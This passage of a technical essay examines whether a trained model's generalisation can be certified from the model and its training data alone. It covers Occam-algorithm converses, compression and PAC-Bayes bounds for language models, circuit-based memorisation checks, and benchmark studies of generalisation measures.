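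The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that its bound doesn't count precision the model doesn't need. Suppose the prior treats all 256 values of each weight in the MNIST network as equally likely. A single network then takes 8 bits per weight. If each weight could take any of 64 values without raising the training error, Merlin could spread $Q$ evenly over those 64, and the count would fall to 2 bits per weight. That is still 670,228 bits in total, far too many for 60,000 examples. A better prior can lower the total further. For instance, it can give more probability to values near each weight's random starting value, so that a weight that hardly moved in training adds very few bits.

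Arthur gets a guarantee about the average error of randomly drawn networks, but this doesn't ensure that any particular network in the collection, such as the one Merlin originally trained, has a low true error.

### Short models for learnable families

Whether the length check is complete depends on how often a sufficiently short model exists. The length limit grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a learner doesn't need to find the shortest model. The length of its models only needs to grow more slowly than the number of examples, because they will then fall under the limit given enough data. An algorithm that always finds consistent models whose length grows this slowly is called an Occam algorithm.

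By the counting argument, every family of rules that has a fast Occam algorithm is PAC learnable. In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse for families that are closed under exception lists, which roughly means that changing a rule's answers on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the family. Programs have this property because one can add the exceptions as "if" statements at the start of the program.

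Such a converse should hold because a fast learning algorithm for the family, if one exists, can be used to build the short model. We give the algorithm examples drawn at random from the training set and ask for an error of at most $\varepsilon'$. Since the training set is the distribution here, the model it returns is wrong on at most $\varepsilon' m$ of the training examples. We add those examples as exceptions, so that the model fits everything. The original model can't be longer than the number of steps the algorithm took to write it, say $(1/\varepsilon')^k$, and each exception takes a fixed number of bits. If we choose $\varepsilon'=m^{-1/(k+1)}$, the length of the original model and the total length of the exceptions both grow like $m^{k/(k+1)}$, which is slower than $m$.

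In Board and Pitt's version, the model's length also depends on the failure probability $\delta$. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, calls this an important limitation and shows that the converse also holds for Occam algorithms whose model length is independent of $\delta$.

For these families, the length check is complete given enough examples, though that may be far more than anyone has. PAC learnability also requires one algorithm to succeed under every distribution of inputs, so the converse does not apply where learning succeeds only because the data are favourable. Nobody has shown that the rules behind photographs or ordinary text belong to a PAC-learnable family.

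### The shortest network that fits the primes

For some rules one can prove directly that the shortest neural network generalises. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, did this for rules that a short program can compute. (This is the statistician Sourav Chatterjee, not the Satrajit Chatterjee who proposed the intrinsic check.)

They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, additions, comparisons, "if" statements and "for" loops, and show how to translate each program into a ReLU neural network. A loop becomes a block of identical layers repeated many times. Such a network would be very long if written out in full, but their encoding of networks has a symbol for "repeat this block $k$ times", so a short program gives a network with a short description.

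Their main example is a program that decides whether a number is prime by testing whether any two smaller numbers multiply to give it. Draw $n$ numbers at random between 1 and $N$, label each as prime or not, and take the shortest network that gets all the labels right. Averaged over samples, the probability that this network is wrong about a new random number is at most

$$\frac{C\ln N}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. Nobody has to tell the network what a prime is. The proof is again a matter of counting. The translated program is one short network that fits the sample, so the shortest network is at least as short. Two short networks that often disagree are unlikely to give the same answers on the whole sample, and there are too few pairs of short networks for any such pair to be a likely exception.

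About one number in $\ln N$ is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error of about $1/\ln N$. For the guarantee to beat this, the sample must be much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, which is about 760 for $N=10^{12}$. That figure leaves out a large constant. The general bound is proportional to $L^3V^2$, where $L$ is the number of statements in the program and $V$ the number of variables. Here $L$ is 11 and $V$ is 9, which gives a factor of 107,811. Even if the remaining constant were 1, the guarantee would beat "not prime" only with about 165 million examples. That is still a tiny fraction of $10^{12}$, and Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis would improve the dependence on $L$ and $V$.

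The analysis also allows for wrong labels. If a small share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, a network can fit them with extra layers that hard-code the exceptions. This causes some overfitting, but for primes the error is at most $\rho$ times a factor that grows with $\ln N$, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

The theorem is about a network that nobody knows how to find except by brute force, and it doesn't cover networks trained by the usual gradient methods. For $N=10^{12}$, the network constructed in the proof would also have more than $10^{48}$ layers, since each loop repeats its block about $10^{24}$ times and one loop sits inside another. Arthur could read its description but never run it, and a check in NP needs a model that runs fast as well as one with a short description.

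### Language models

The MNIST network fails the length check because it has 45 bits of weights for each training example. Large language models can have far fewer bits per example. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, that is 0.2 bits per token.

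The simple bound needs independent examples, but the tokens in a document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues at first treated whole documents as the examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, and that Lotfi and colleagues had to compress their models more than a hundredfold to get a non-vacuous bound. The compression ruined the models' performance. Lotfi and colleagues then changed the quantity they were bounding so that every token could count as an example.

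The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats is what a model would have if it were choosing among $e^2\approx7$ equally likely tokens. For a text of $D$ tokens, the new quantity is

$$\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_h(X_k\mid X_{<k})\;\big|\;X_{<k}\big]$$

Here $X_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $X_{<k}$ is all the text before it. The formula keeps each passage of the training text fixed and redraws only the next token. A low value shows that the model has not merely memorised how each passage continues, but not that it predicts well after passages it has never seen. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which makes the quantity quite different from true error on new documents.

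They tightened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let $C$ be the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for $\delta$, and let $V$ be the number of different tokens. The difference between the certified loss and the training loss is then at most

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{the loss from rounding the weights}$$

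where $\Sigma$ measures the variation. For a typical model with 50,000 possible tokens and weights rounded to 3 bits, Finzi and colleagues estimate a total of about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the certified loss is then about 3.8. This corresponds to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 on the training data and 50,000 for random guessing.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The bound improved as the models grew, but they left out the largest model because rounding did not work on it. The guarantee applies only to the rounded models, with their predictions mixed with a small amount of random guessing to prevent infinite losses.

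With rounding, the description still grows with the number of weights, even if training has taught the model very little. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training instead. It uses two models, a teacher that learns from real data and a student that learns only from text it has generated itself. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed. The teacher picks one so that the chosen batch looks like a random sample from the teacher, and the student trains on it. The numbers of the chosen batches are then enough to rebuild the student exactly. If the student already agrees with the teacher, almost any candidate will do and the number is short. Each step adds roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student to the length of the description.

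For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the resulting descriptions take about 1 bit per weight. On web text split into single characters, with 2 billion characters of training data, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing at random among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56. When the training data grew with the model, the certified gap at 247 million weights was 0.26 nats. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with up to a billion weights on ordinary tokens. With 20 training tokens per weight, their bound was tighter than the one for 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm.

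The description length also grows as a model memorises its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data the description grew fast enough to make the bound worse.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher that learned from the real data, and it concerns the same next-token loss as before. Its main limitation as a certificate is that Qiu and colleagues calculated how long the descriptions would be without producing them. The theorem only requires that a short description exists, but Arthur needs the actual string, since otherwise he has to trust Merlin's figure for its length. To produce the string, the teacher would have to search for the right batch among a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the divergence. Splitting each batch into smaller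 blocks makes the search faster but the string longer. Decoding the string would take Arthur about as much computing as training the student.

### Guarantees for the network itself

These bounds for large networks apply to a rounded, randomised or retrained model, but Merlin wants a certificate for the network he already has. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to provide one. They divide the space of possible examples into regions and count how many training examples fall into each. Their bound is the training error plus terms calculated from these counts. They report non-vacuous results for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 600 million weights. For one large network with an error of 0.2 on validation data, the bound is 0.3.

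The added terms depend on the data and the regions, but not on the model. If they come to at most 0.3 for this network, the same is true for a lookup table of the same training set. The table's training error is zero, so the formula would certify a true error of at most 0.3, although the table is wrong on almost every new photograph. The theorem as stated allows the model to depend on the training data and does not exclude the table, so either it needs a further condition or its proof contains a mistake. Bazinet and colleagues describe Than and Phan's guarantees as vacuous.

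The same objection applies to any bound that adds a model-independent term to the training error and is supposed to hold for models chosen after seeing the data. Like the capacity of a family, such a term is the same for a good network and for one that has memorised its data. The length bound can distinguish them because it increases with the model's length, and a lookup table of the data is long.

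Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network $f$ with the help of a second model $h$, which is simple enough to have a good bound of its own. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$L_D(f)\le L_D(h)+\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)\neq h(x)]$$

If the simple model $h$ has a certified error of at most 5 per cent and disagrees with $f$ on at most 2 per cent of inputs, the error of $f$ is at most 7 per cent. The guarantee for $h$ can come from a short description, sample compression or PAC-Bayes. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They report much tighter bounds than earlier computable ones for unmodified networks.

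Estimating how often the models disagree requires inputs that played no part in training, so the check is extrinsic. But these inputs don't need labels. That would help Arthur, because new company accounts appear months before anyone knows the stock returns that follow. If Merlin has committed to both models by the time the new accounts appear, and these come from the same distribution as the old ones, Arthur can estimate the disagreement without waiting for the returns.

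## Detecting memorisation inside a model's circuit

Chatterjee and Mishchenko built a check, Counterfactual Simulation, that tests how a model arrives at its answers, which a length limit doesn't take into account. They reasoned that a model that has memorised an example probably contains some part that responds to that example and hardly any others. Disturbing every part that responds so rarely should make a lookup table far less accurate, while a model that relies on patterns common to many examples should lose little accuracy.

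### Counting and flipping rare signals

The first step is to convert the model into a logic circuit, which is a network of gates that each take one or two bits and output one bit. Any model that runs on a digital computer can take this form. In a neural network with fixed 8-bit weights, for example, multiplying by a weight becomes a fixed arrangement of shifts and additions, and each addition becomes a few dozen gates. The check therefore works the same way for neural networks, random forests and lookup tables, and Arthur doesn't need to know which he has.

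He then runs every training example through the circuit and counts, for each gate, how many examples make it output 0 and how many make it output 1. Write $n_g(v)$ for the number of examples on which gate $g$ outputs $v$. The value $v$ is rare for that gate if

$$n_g(v)\le l$$

where $l$ is a small whole number. Next, Arthur runs the examples through the circuit again. This time, whenever a gate computes a value that is rare for it, he flips the value and lets the later gates work with the flipped one. The result of the check is the difference between the training accuracy in the first run and the accuracy in the second. With $l=0$ nothing changes, because every value that occurs in the first run occurs at least once. A larger $l$ disturbs more of the circuit, and one can plot the accuracy against $l$ instead of settling on a single value.

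The lookup table for MNIST has a gate for each stored image that outputs 1 if the input is identical to that image and 0 otherwise. If all the training images are different, each gate outputs 1 on one of them and 0 on the other 59,999. Suppose $l=1$ and the input is a training image of a 7. Its matching gate computes a 1, which is rare for that gate, so Arthur flips it to 0. The other matching gates compute 0, which is common, so he leaves them unchanged. The circuit now finds no match and returns its default answer, "0".

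Each matching gate is the last in a tree of smaller gates that compare the two images pixel by pixel. Some of these smaller gates may have rare values too, but flipping them from 1 to 0 also prevents a match, because a match requires all of them to be 1. The table therefore answers "0" for every training image, and its accuracy falls from 100 per cent to chance at the smallest possible setting.

The check is also fast enough to serve as a verifier for a problem in NP, since its running time is proportional to the number of gates times the number of examples. With 50 million gates and 60,000 examples, each run takes 3 trillion gate evaluations. A processor can evaluate a gate on 64 examples at once, which reduces this to about 47 billion operations.

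### The networks trained on MNIST

Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested the check on three versions of their MNIST network. They trained one on the true labels for two epochs (passes through the training data), one on the true labels for 100 epochs, and one on random labels. Each network compiled to between 35 and 52 million gates, or roughly 100 to 155 gates per weight.

At $l=64$, Arthur flips any value that occurs on at most about one training example in a thousand. The network trained on random labels lost about 45 percentage points of training accuracy. The networks trained on true labels lost 20 points after 100 epochs of training and 1.4 points after two. The check therefore separated the network that had learned nothing useful from the two that had, using only the gates and the training data. Of those two, it gave the worse score to the one trained for longer, which had more opportunity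 to overfit.

An example that produces no rare values goes through the second run unchanged, so Chatterjee and Mishchenko also counted these examples. The losses in accuracy already limit how many of them there can be. In the second run, the random-label network misclassified at least 27,000 images that it had previously classified correctly, and each of these must have produced at least one rare value. Since at most 64 images produce any given rare value, the circuit must have at least 422 rare values. By the same reasoning, the network trained for 100 epochs has at least 188, and the one trained for two epochs has at least 14.

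A loss of 45 points is large, but the lookup table loses twice as much at $l=1$. The random-label network still did much better than guessing after Arthur had flipped every value specific to 64 or fewer images. If it had stored each image separately, with its own detector, it would have collapsed as the lookup table did. From such comparisons, and from further runs with half the labels randomised, Chatterjee and Mishchenko inferred that networks do not memorise by brute force. They argued that even when the labels are random, training finds patterns that many examples share and combines them to fit the labels.

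In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) developed this into a theory of why networks generalise. Each training step averages the changes that would help the individual examples, so changes that help many examples end up stronger than changes that help only one. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) derived a bound from the theory, but they call it "extremely loose". The bound also depends on how the examples interact throughout training, so Arthur can't use it as an intrinsic check of a finished model.

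However, the inference about memorisation assumes that a part which stores a single example will show up as a rare signal, and this may not hold in a neural network. Each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs, so the network could also store an example as many small adjustments to signals that other examples use all the time. Counterfactual Simulation could miss this form of memorisation, and the network would then appear to rely on common patterns.

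### The same function with different wiring

A more basic weakness is that the result depends on how the circuit is wired, even if the function it computes stays the same. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs and should answer yes if $a$ is true and at least one of $b$ and $c$ is true. There are two obvious circuits for this:

$$(a\text{ and }b)\text{ or }(a\text{ and }c)\qquad\qquad a\text{ and }(b\text{ or }c)$$

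Take a training set of 1,000 examples with the following inputs:

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Number of examples | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 450 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 250 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | no |

Both circuits get every example right. In the first, the gate for "$a$ and $b$" outputs 1 on only 50 examples. At $l=64$ Arthur flips that output, so those 50 examples get the answer no and accuracy falls to 95 per cent. In the second circuit, "$b$ or $c$" is true for 750 examples and the final gate outputs 1 for 500. No gate output is rare, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Arthur gives the two circuits different scores even though they give the same answer on every possible input and so have the same true error.

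Experiments with random forests showed that this matters in practice. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends in a leaf, which holds an answer. Chatterjee and Mishchenko found that a forest fitted to random labels lost less accuracy under the check than a neural network that generalised. Any cut-off that accepts the network would therefore also accept the forest, even though the forest has learned nothing about digits.

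The wiring may be part of the reason. One way to build a tree is to give each leaf a gate that outputs 1 when an image reaches that leaf. If the leaf holds one memorised image, this gate is as easy to detect as a matching gate in the lookup table. One can also build the tree upwards from the leaves, with a switch for each question that takes the outputs of the two branches below it and passes one on. Every branch computes an output for every image, including images that don't belong there, and the switches higher up discard the outputs that aren't needed. No gate in this circuit indicates that an image has reached its leaf. As long as each question divides the whole training set fairly evenly, most of the signals are common, however few images each leaf holds.

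Tree size distinguishes the two cases more reliably. Chatterjee and Mishchenko found that trees must be much larger to fit random labels than true ones, because with random labels they can't group similar images and need a separate leaf for many of them. A length limit would therefore penalise the forest that passes the circuit check.

### Memorising with parity

Merlin can do even better with parity, which Chatterjee and Mishchenko used to show that a memorising circuit need not contain any rare signals. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training inputs are 110, 011 and 111, and their labels are 1, 1 and 0. Merlin looks for a choice of positions whose parity gives the right label each time. Let $w_i$ be 1 if he includes position $i$ and 0 if he leaves it out. Counting only whether each sum is odd or even, he needs

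$$w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_2+w_3=1,\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=0$$

The first and third equations give $w_3=1$, so $w_2=0$ and $w_1=1$. The parity of the first and third bits therefore fits all the labels. Merlin could have solved the equations in the same way if the labels had been different, because no input here is a sum of the others.

The method also works on a larger scale. A set of 1,000 random strings of 1,100 bits is almost certain to have the same property, so Merlin can find a parity that fits them however they are labelled. He does this by solving 1,000 equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. If the labels are random, his model gets all the training examples right but new ones right only half the time.

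The resulting circuit is a chain of gates that updates a running parity one bit at a time. At each stage, the running parity is normally 1 for about half of the training examples. Each update needs a few smaller gates, and even these normally output 1 for about 250 of the 1,000 examples, so Arthur finds nothing to flip at $l=64$. The model has perfect training accuracy and loses none of it under the check, although it does no better than chance on new data.

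### What Arthur can conclude from a pass

To turn Counterfactual Simulation into a check that accepts or rejects, Arthur needs a cut-off. He might accept a model if its training error is low and it loses at most five points of accuracy at $l=64$. Merlin can use the parity circuit to pass this check on practically every sample of random strings, so the check is not sound. A stricter cut-off won't help, since the circuit loses no accuracy.

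The check does better on completeness, which requires only one generalising model to pass. On MNIST, the network trained for two epochs would pass. But Arthur would reject the network trained for 100 epochs, which also generalises.

Arthur may also have to reject good models whenever the data contain many small groups. For example, a diagnostic model might cover 60,000 patients with 1,000 different diseases, about 60 patients for each. The model would naturally have one output per disease, and each output would be 1 for about 60 patients. At $l=64$, Arthur would flip most of the correct diagnoses, even though the signals are rare because the diseases are rare and not because of overfitting.

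In reply to the objection about wiring, Chatterjee and Mishchenko argue that Merlin has to find a structure that convinces Arthur, much as a mathematician has to write a proof that others can follow. Arthur doesn't have to recognise a good model in every form it could take. In the example with three inputs, Merlin would submit the second circuit.

This is a good answer when the check rejects a model that generalises, but not when it accepts one that doesn't. If Merlin may choose the structure, he can also remove the rare signals from a circuit that memorises. Arthur could try to undo this by rewriting every circuit in a standard form before he checks it. All circuits that compute the same function would need to have the same standard form, and nobody knows a fast algorithm even for deciding whether two circuits are equivalent.

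A length limit would stop the parity trick. The model takes 1,100 bits to describe, one for each position, which is more than one bit per training example and too many for any useful guarantee. But then the length limit provides all of the soundness, and the circuit check can only reject models that would otherwise have received a valid certificate.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko left open whether there is a more robust intrinsic method than theirs. The later theorem by Gastpar and colleagues limits how accurately such a method can estimate true error, but does not rule out a sound check. Chatterjee and Mishchenko also hoped for learning algorithms that would output a certificate along with the model. Such an algorithm could organise the circuit to help Arthur from the start, so Merlin would not have to look for a convincing structure afterwards.

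### Looking for memorised examples in neurons

No later work seems to apply Counterfactual Simulation itself, but other researchers have tested the idea behind it with neurons in place of gates. One of these tests, in the earlier paper *On the importance of single directions for generalization (2018)*, compared 200 networks that had the same layout and were all trained on CIFAR-10, but differed in how well they generalised. It disabled more and more units in each network and tracked the accuracy. The five networks that generalised best lost less accuracy as units were disabled than the five that generalised worst. The paper's explanation is that a network that memorises has to use more of its capacity, and so depends on more of its units.

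*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves (2021)* uses a similar curve. The algorithm disturbs one layer with increasing strength and records the network's accuracy at each step. Unlike scores computed from norms, sharpness or spectra, the curve tracks what happens to the data inside the network. But the disturbance doesn't single out rare signals, so the curve measures how fragile a layer is in general.

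*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized? (2023)* searches for stored examples more directly. For a given training example, it finds the neuron that matters most for the network's answer, sets it to zero, and repeats this until the answer becomes wrong. For over 90 per cent of the memorised examples, zeroing fewer than ten neurons was enough, whereas examples with correct labels needed significantly more. This suggests that an example can be classified as memorised or mislabelled if zeroing very few neurons changes the answer.

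The result appears to support the assumption that memorised examples have their own small parts of the network, but there is another possible explanation. When a mislabelled image resembles hundreds of correctly labelled ones, the network may produce the wrong label by only a small margin. Removing almost any few neurons that contribute to that answer could then change it to the correct label, even if the network had stored the example across many more.

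*Reason to Rote (2025)* provides evidence for this kind of distributed storage in language models trained on reasoning tasks, including addition, with some wrong answers. Early in training, at step 1,000, the addition model still gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems with wrong training labels. By the end it had memorised those labels, which allowed a comparison of the same neurons before and after memorisation. One neuron had responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For one memorised problem, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, though it still responded normally to other sums.

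A count of rare values might well miss such a change, because the neuron is inactive for many sums and low values are common. A low value is unusual only when the sum is in a range where the neuron normally responds. To detect this, Arthur would have to count combinations of signals, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of signals in each.

Memorisation of text can be much more concentrated. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models (2026)* reports experiments on the Pythia models, which sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Disabling a tiny share of the parameters stopped a Pythia model with a billion parameters from reproducing the memorised passages in the sample. In smaller models, disabling a single attention head (a component that carries information between words) had the same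 effect. The location mattered, because disabling parameters in the input embeddings, which turn words into numbers, harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text as fast as it removed the memorised passages.

Finding these parameters required a record of how each one had influenced memorisation during training, so the method is extrinsic. Arthur can't use it if Merlin delivers only the finished model. The method also starts from passages that the model is known to have memorised, whereas Arthur wants to find out whether it has memorised any.

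Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the model and its training data. They split a training passage into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$, and compute

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model continues $p$ with $s$. The denominator is the average probability of $s$ after openings drawn at random from the training data. If the model is likely to write "John Doe" after many different openings, the ratio is low, and the model has probably learned a common phrase. If $s$ is likely only after $p$, the ratio is high, which suggests memorisation.

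To validate the test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 50 times with a different passage left out each time. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with how much the model's prediction of a passage depended on having seen it. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised were common ones. This was also true of around 40 per cent of the sequences in another collection, although each occurs only once in the training data. A passage can therefore be unique in the training set and still be easy to produce from common patterns.

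Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't answer Arthur's question, because memorisation and overfitting are distinct, as *SoK (2023)*, a survey of research on memorisation, points out. A language model may recite someone's telephone number and still predict new text almost as well as its training text. Counting memorised passages can show which training data a model might leak, but it doesn't bound the model's true error.

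## Scoring a model by its weights

Counterfactual Simulation is one of many attempts to detect overfitting in a finished network. Most of the others reduce the network to a single number, called a generalisation measure, which should rise (or, for some measures, fall) as the gap between true error and training error grows. Arthur could compute most of these numbers from the weights and the training data alone. Researchers have tested dozens of them on thousands of networks.

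### Margin, sharpness and spectrum

A network that sorts images into classes computes a number $f(x)[j]$ for each class $j$ and answers with the class that has the highest number. Its margin on a training example $x$ with the right answer $y$ is

$$\gamma(x)=f(x)[y]-\max_{j\neq y}f(x)[j]$$

A large margin seems reassuring, but anyone can multiply the weights of the last layer by ten. This makes every margin ten times larger and changes none of the answers. The spectrally normalised margin corrects for this:

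$$\frac{\gamma}{\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a low but typical margin, such as the 10th percentile over the training set, and $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. A large normalised margin therefore means that most training images are some distance from any image the network would classify differently.

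In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound on the true error based on this quantity and on how far each layer's weights are from a matrix fixed in advance. The bound holds for all networks at once, so Arthur could use it as a sound check. But the check would fall short on completeness, because bounds of this type are vacuous for nearly all networks that people train.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. (The loss is a smooth substitute for the training error.) If $w$ stands for all the weights and $\epsilon$ for a change of length at most $\rho$, the worst-case sharpness is

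$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\big[L_S(w+\epsilon)-L_S(w)\big]$$

A network with low sharpness is called flat. PAC-Bayes connects flatness to generalisation, since weights that tolerate imprecision take fewer bits to describe. But the PAC-Bayes bound also counts the distance from the prior, which sharpness does not measure, so the theorem does not cover sharpness alone.

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool developed by Charles Martin, uses more of the spectrum than its largest value. For each layer it computes the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^{\top}W$, the largest of which is the square of the spectral norm. If the weights are random, the eigenvalues stop at a fairly sharp edge. Training creates correlations between weights, which stretch the distribution into a long tail, and the tool fits a power law to that tail:

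$$\text{density of eigenvalues near }\lambda\;\propto\;\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

According to Martin, layers in well-trained networks have an $\alpha$ between about 2 and 6. He takes a higher value as a sign that the layer has learned little, and a value below 2 as a sign of overfitting. The tool needs no data, but the weights alone determine neither the training error nor the true error, so Arthur would at least have to measure the training error separately.

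### Learning the score from other networks

A computer can also find the formula. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained 120,000 convolutional networks, the usual type for images, on four datasets. It summarised each network's weights with simple statistics, such as averages and spreads, and trained a second model to predict the network's accuracy from them. The predictions accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy. A predictor could also rank networks trained on a dataset not used in its own training.

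The statistics presumably reflect how the training went, which has a large effect on accuracy, but they don't determine what the network computes. If Merlin randomly shuffles the weights within each layer, the averages and spreads stay the same, and so does the predicted accuracy, but the network's actual accuracy falls to chance. Arthur would catch this particular trick by measuring the training error, but the example shows that the prediction is reliable only for weights produced by ordinary training.

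### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including network depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks, on which they tested more than 40 measures.

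Training stopped for each network when its loss reached the same low value. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

Each measure was scored by checking, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from $-1$ to $1$, and a measure unrelated to generalisation gets about 0. A stricter version, $\Psi$, compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results. A measure that reflected only the depth of the network would get a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of just 0.11.

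| Measure | $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 70% | 0.398 |
| Inverse of the margin, not normalised | 0.124 | 56% | 0.121 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 |
| *For comparison: true gap with noise of 2 points* | 0.714 | 86% | 0.487 |
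| *For comparison: true gap with noise of 5 points* | 0.438 | 72% | 0.256 |

The best measure ranked the networks slightly better than someone who knew each gap to within about five percentage points. The spectral bound did much worse than a coin flip. It was misleading about all seven settings, especially depth, where the correlation was $-0.908$. The deeper networks in the collection generalised better, but the bound tends to grow with depth because it multiplies the norms of all the layers.

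Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. A measure can have a good average and still fail every time under certain conditions, and a theory that explains generalisation should not do that. They compared pairs of training set-ups that differed in one setting, such as four layers against five. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each set-up, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They left out comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

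One study tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks and found that every measure had at least one type of comparison in which it picked the wrong network every time. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, though some norm-based bounds occasionally rose when the network had more data. The effects of changing depth were harder to predict. One measure based on PAC-Bayes and flatness did well at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely when going from four to five.

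### The 2020 competition

The organisers of a competition at the NeurIPS conference asked for something close to Arthur's check. Each team submitted a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers ran the programs on networks the teams had never had access to. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet two with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy.

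The organisers scored the entries by conditional mutual information, which measures how much a program's ranking of two networks reveals about which has the larger gap, given some of the training settings. Scores run from 0 to 100 and ignore direction, so a program that ranked every pair backwards would also score 100.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which relied more on the signals inside the network and its answers to altered images than on the weights. It multiplied two numbers. The first was the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the scatter of the internal signals within each class with the distance between classes. The second was how often the network misclassified half-and-half blends of two training images with the same label. If some of the training labels are random,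 many blends mix images of different objects, and the network is likely to misclassify them.

The entry scored 43.99, 12.59, 9.24 and 25.86 on the four final tasks, an average of 22.9. If both orders of a pair were equally likely, these scores would correspond to ranking roughly 68 to 87 per cent of pairs correctly. The same entry scored 0.00 on the CIFAR-10 networks that the organisers had released for practice. Natekar and Sharma report 1.77 for sharpness on those networks and 1.54 for the product of spectral norms divided by the margin.

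Merlin could defeat the blending test with a slightly improved lookup table. Given an input $x$, the table computes $2x-x_i$ for each stored image $x_i$ and checks whether the result is also a stored image with the same label as $x_i$. If so, $x$ is a half-and-half blend of the two, and the table returns their label. It gets all the blends and training images right but still answers "0" to almost every new image.

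Later work improved the predictions for the competition's networks by measuring each network's accuracy on synthetic test images. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that this accuracy is very predictive of how well a network generalises, but notes that the method does not link generalisation to any characteristic of the model.

### From a ranking to a guarantee

Even a measure with a $\tau$ of 1 couldn't serve Arthur as a certificate, because $\tau$ depends only on the order of the networks. If the true error of every network in the collection were 20 percentage points higher, $\tau$ would be the same. Arthur has a single model and wants to know whether its true error is below 5 per cent. To turn a score into an error rate, he would need networks whose true error he already knew, and that requires hold-out data.

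The results for the spectral bound show that correlation and soundness have little to do with each other. The bound is a theorem, but it ranked 77 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Arthur could have ranked the networks better by preferring those with the *worst* bound than by using the best sharpness measure. Preferring the worst bound would be a good rule of thumb for this collection of networks, but no theorem supports it.

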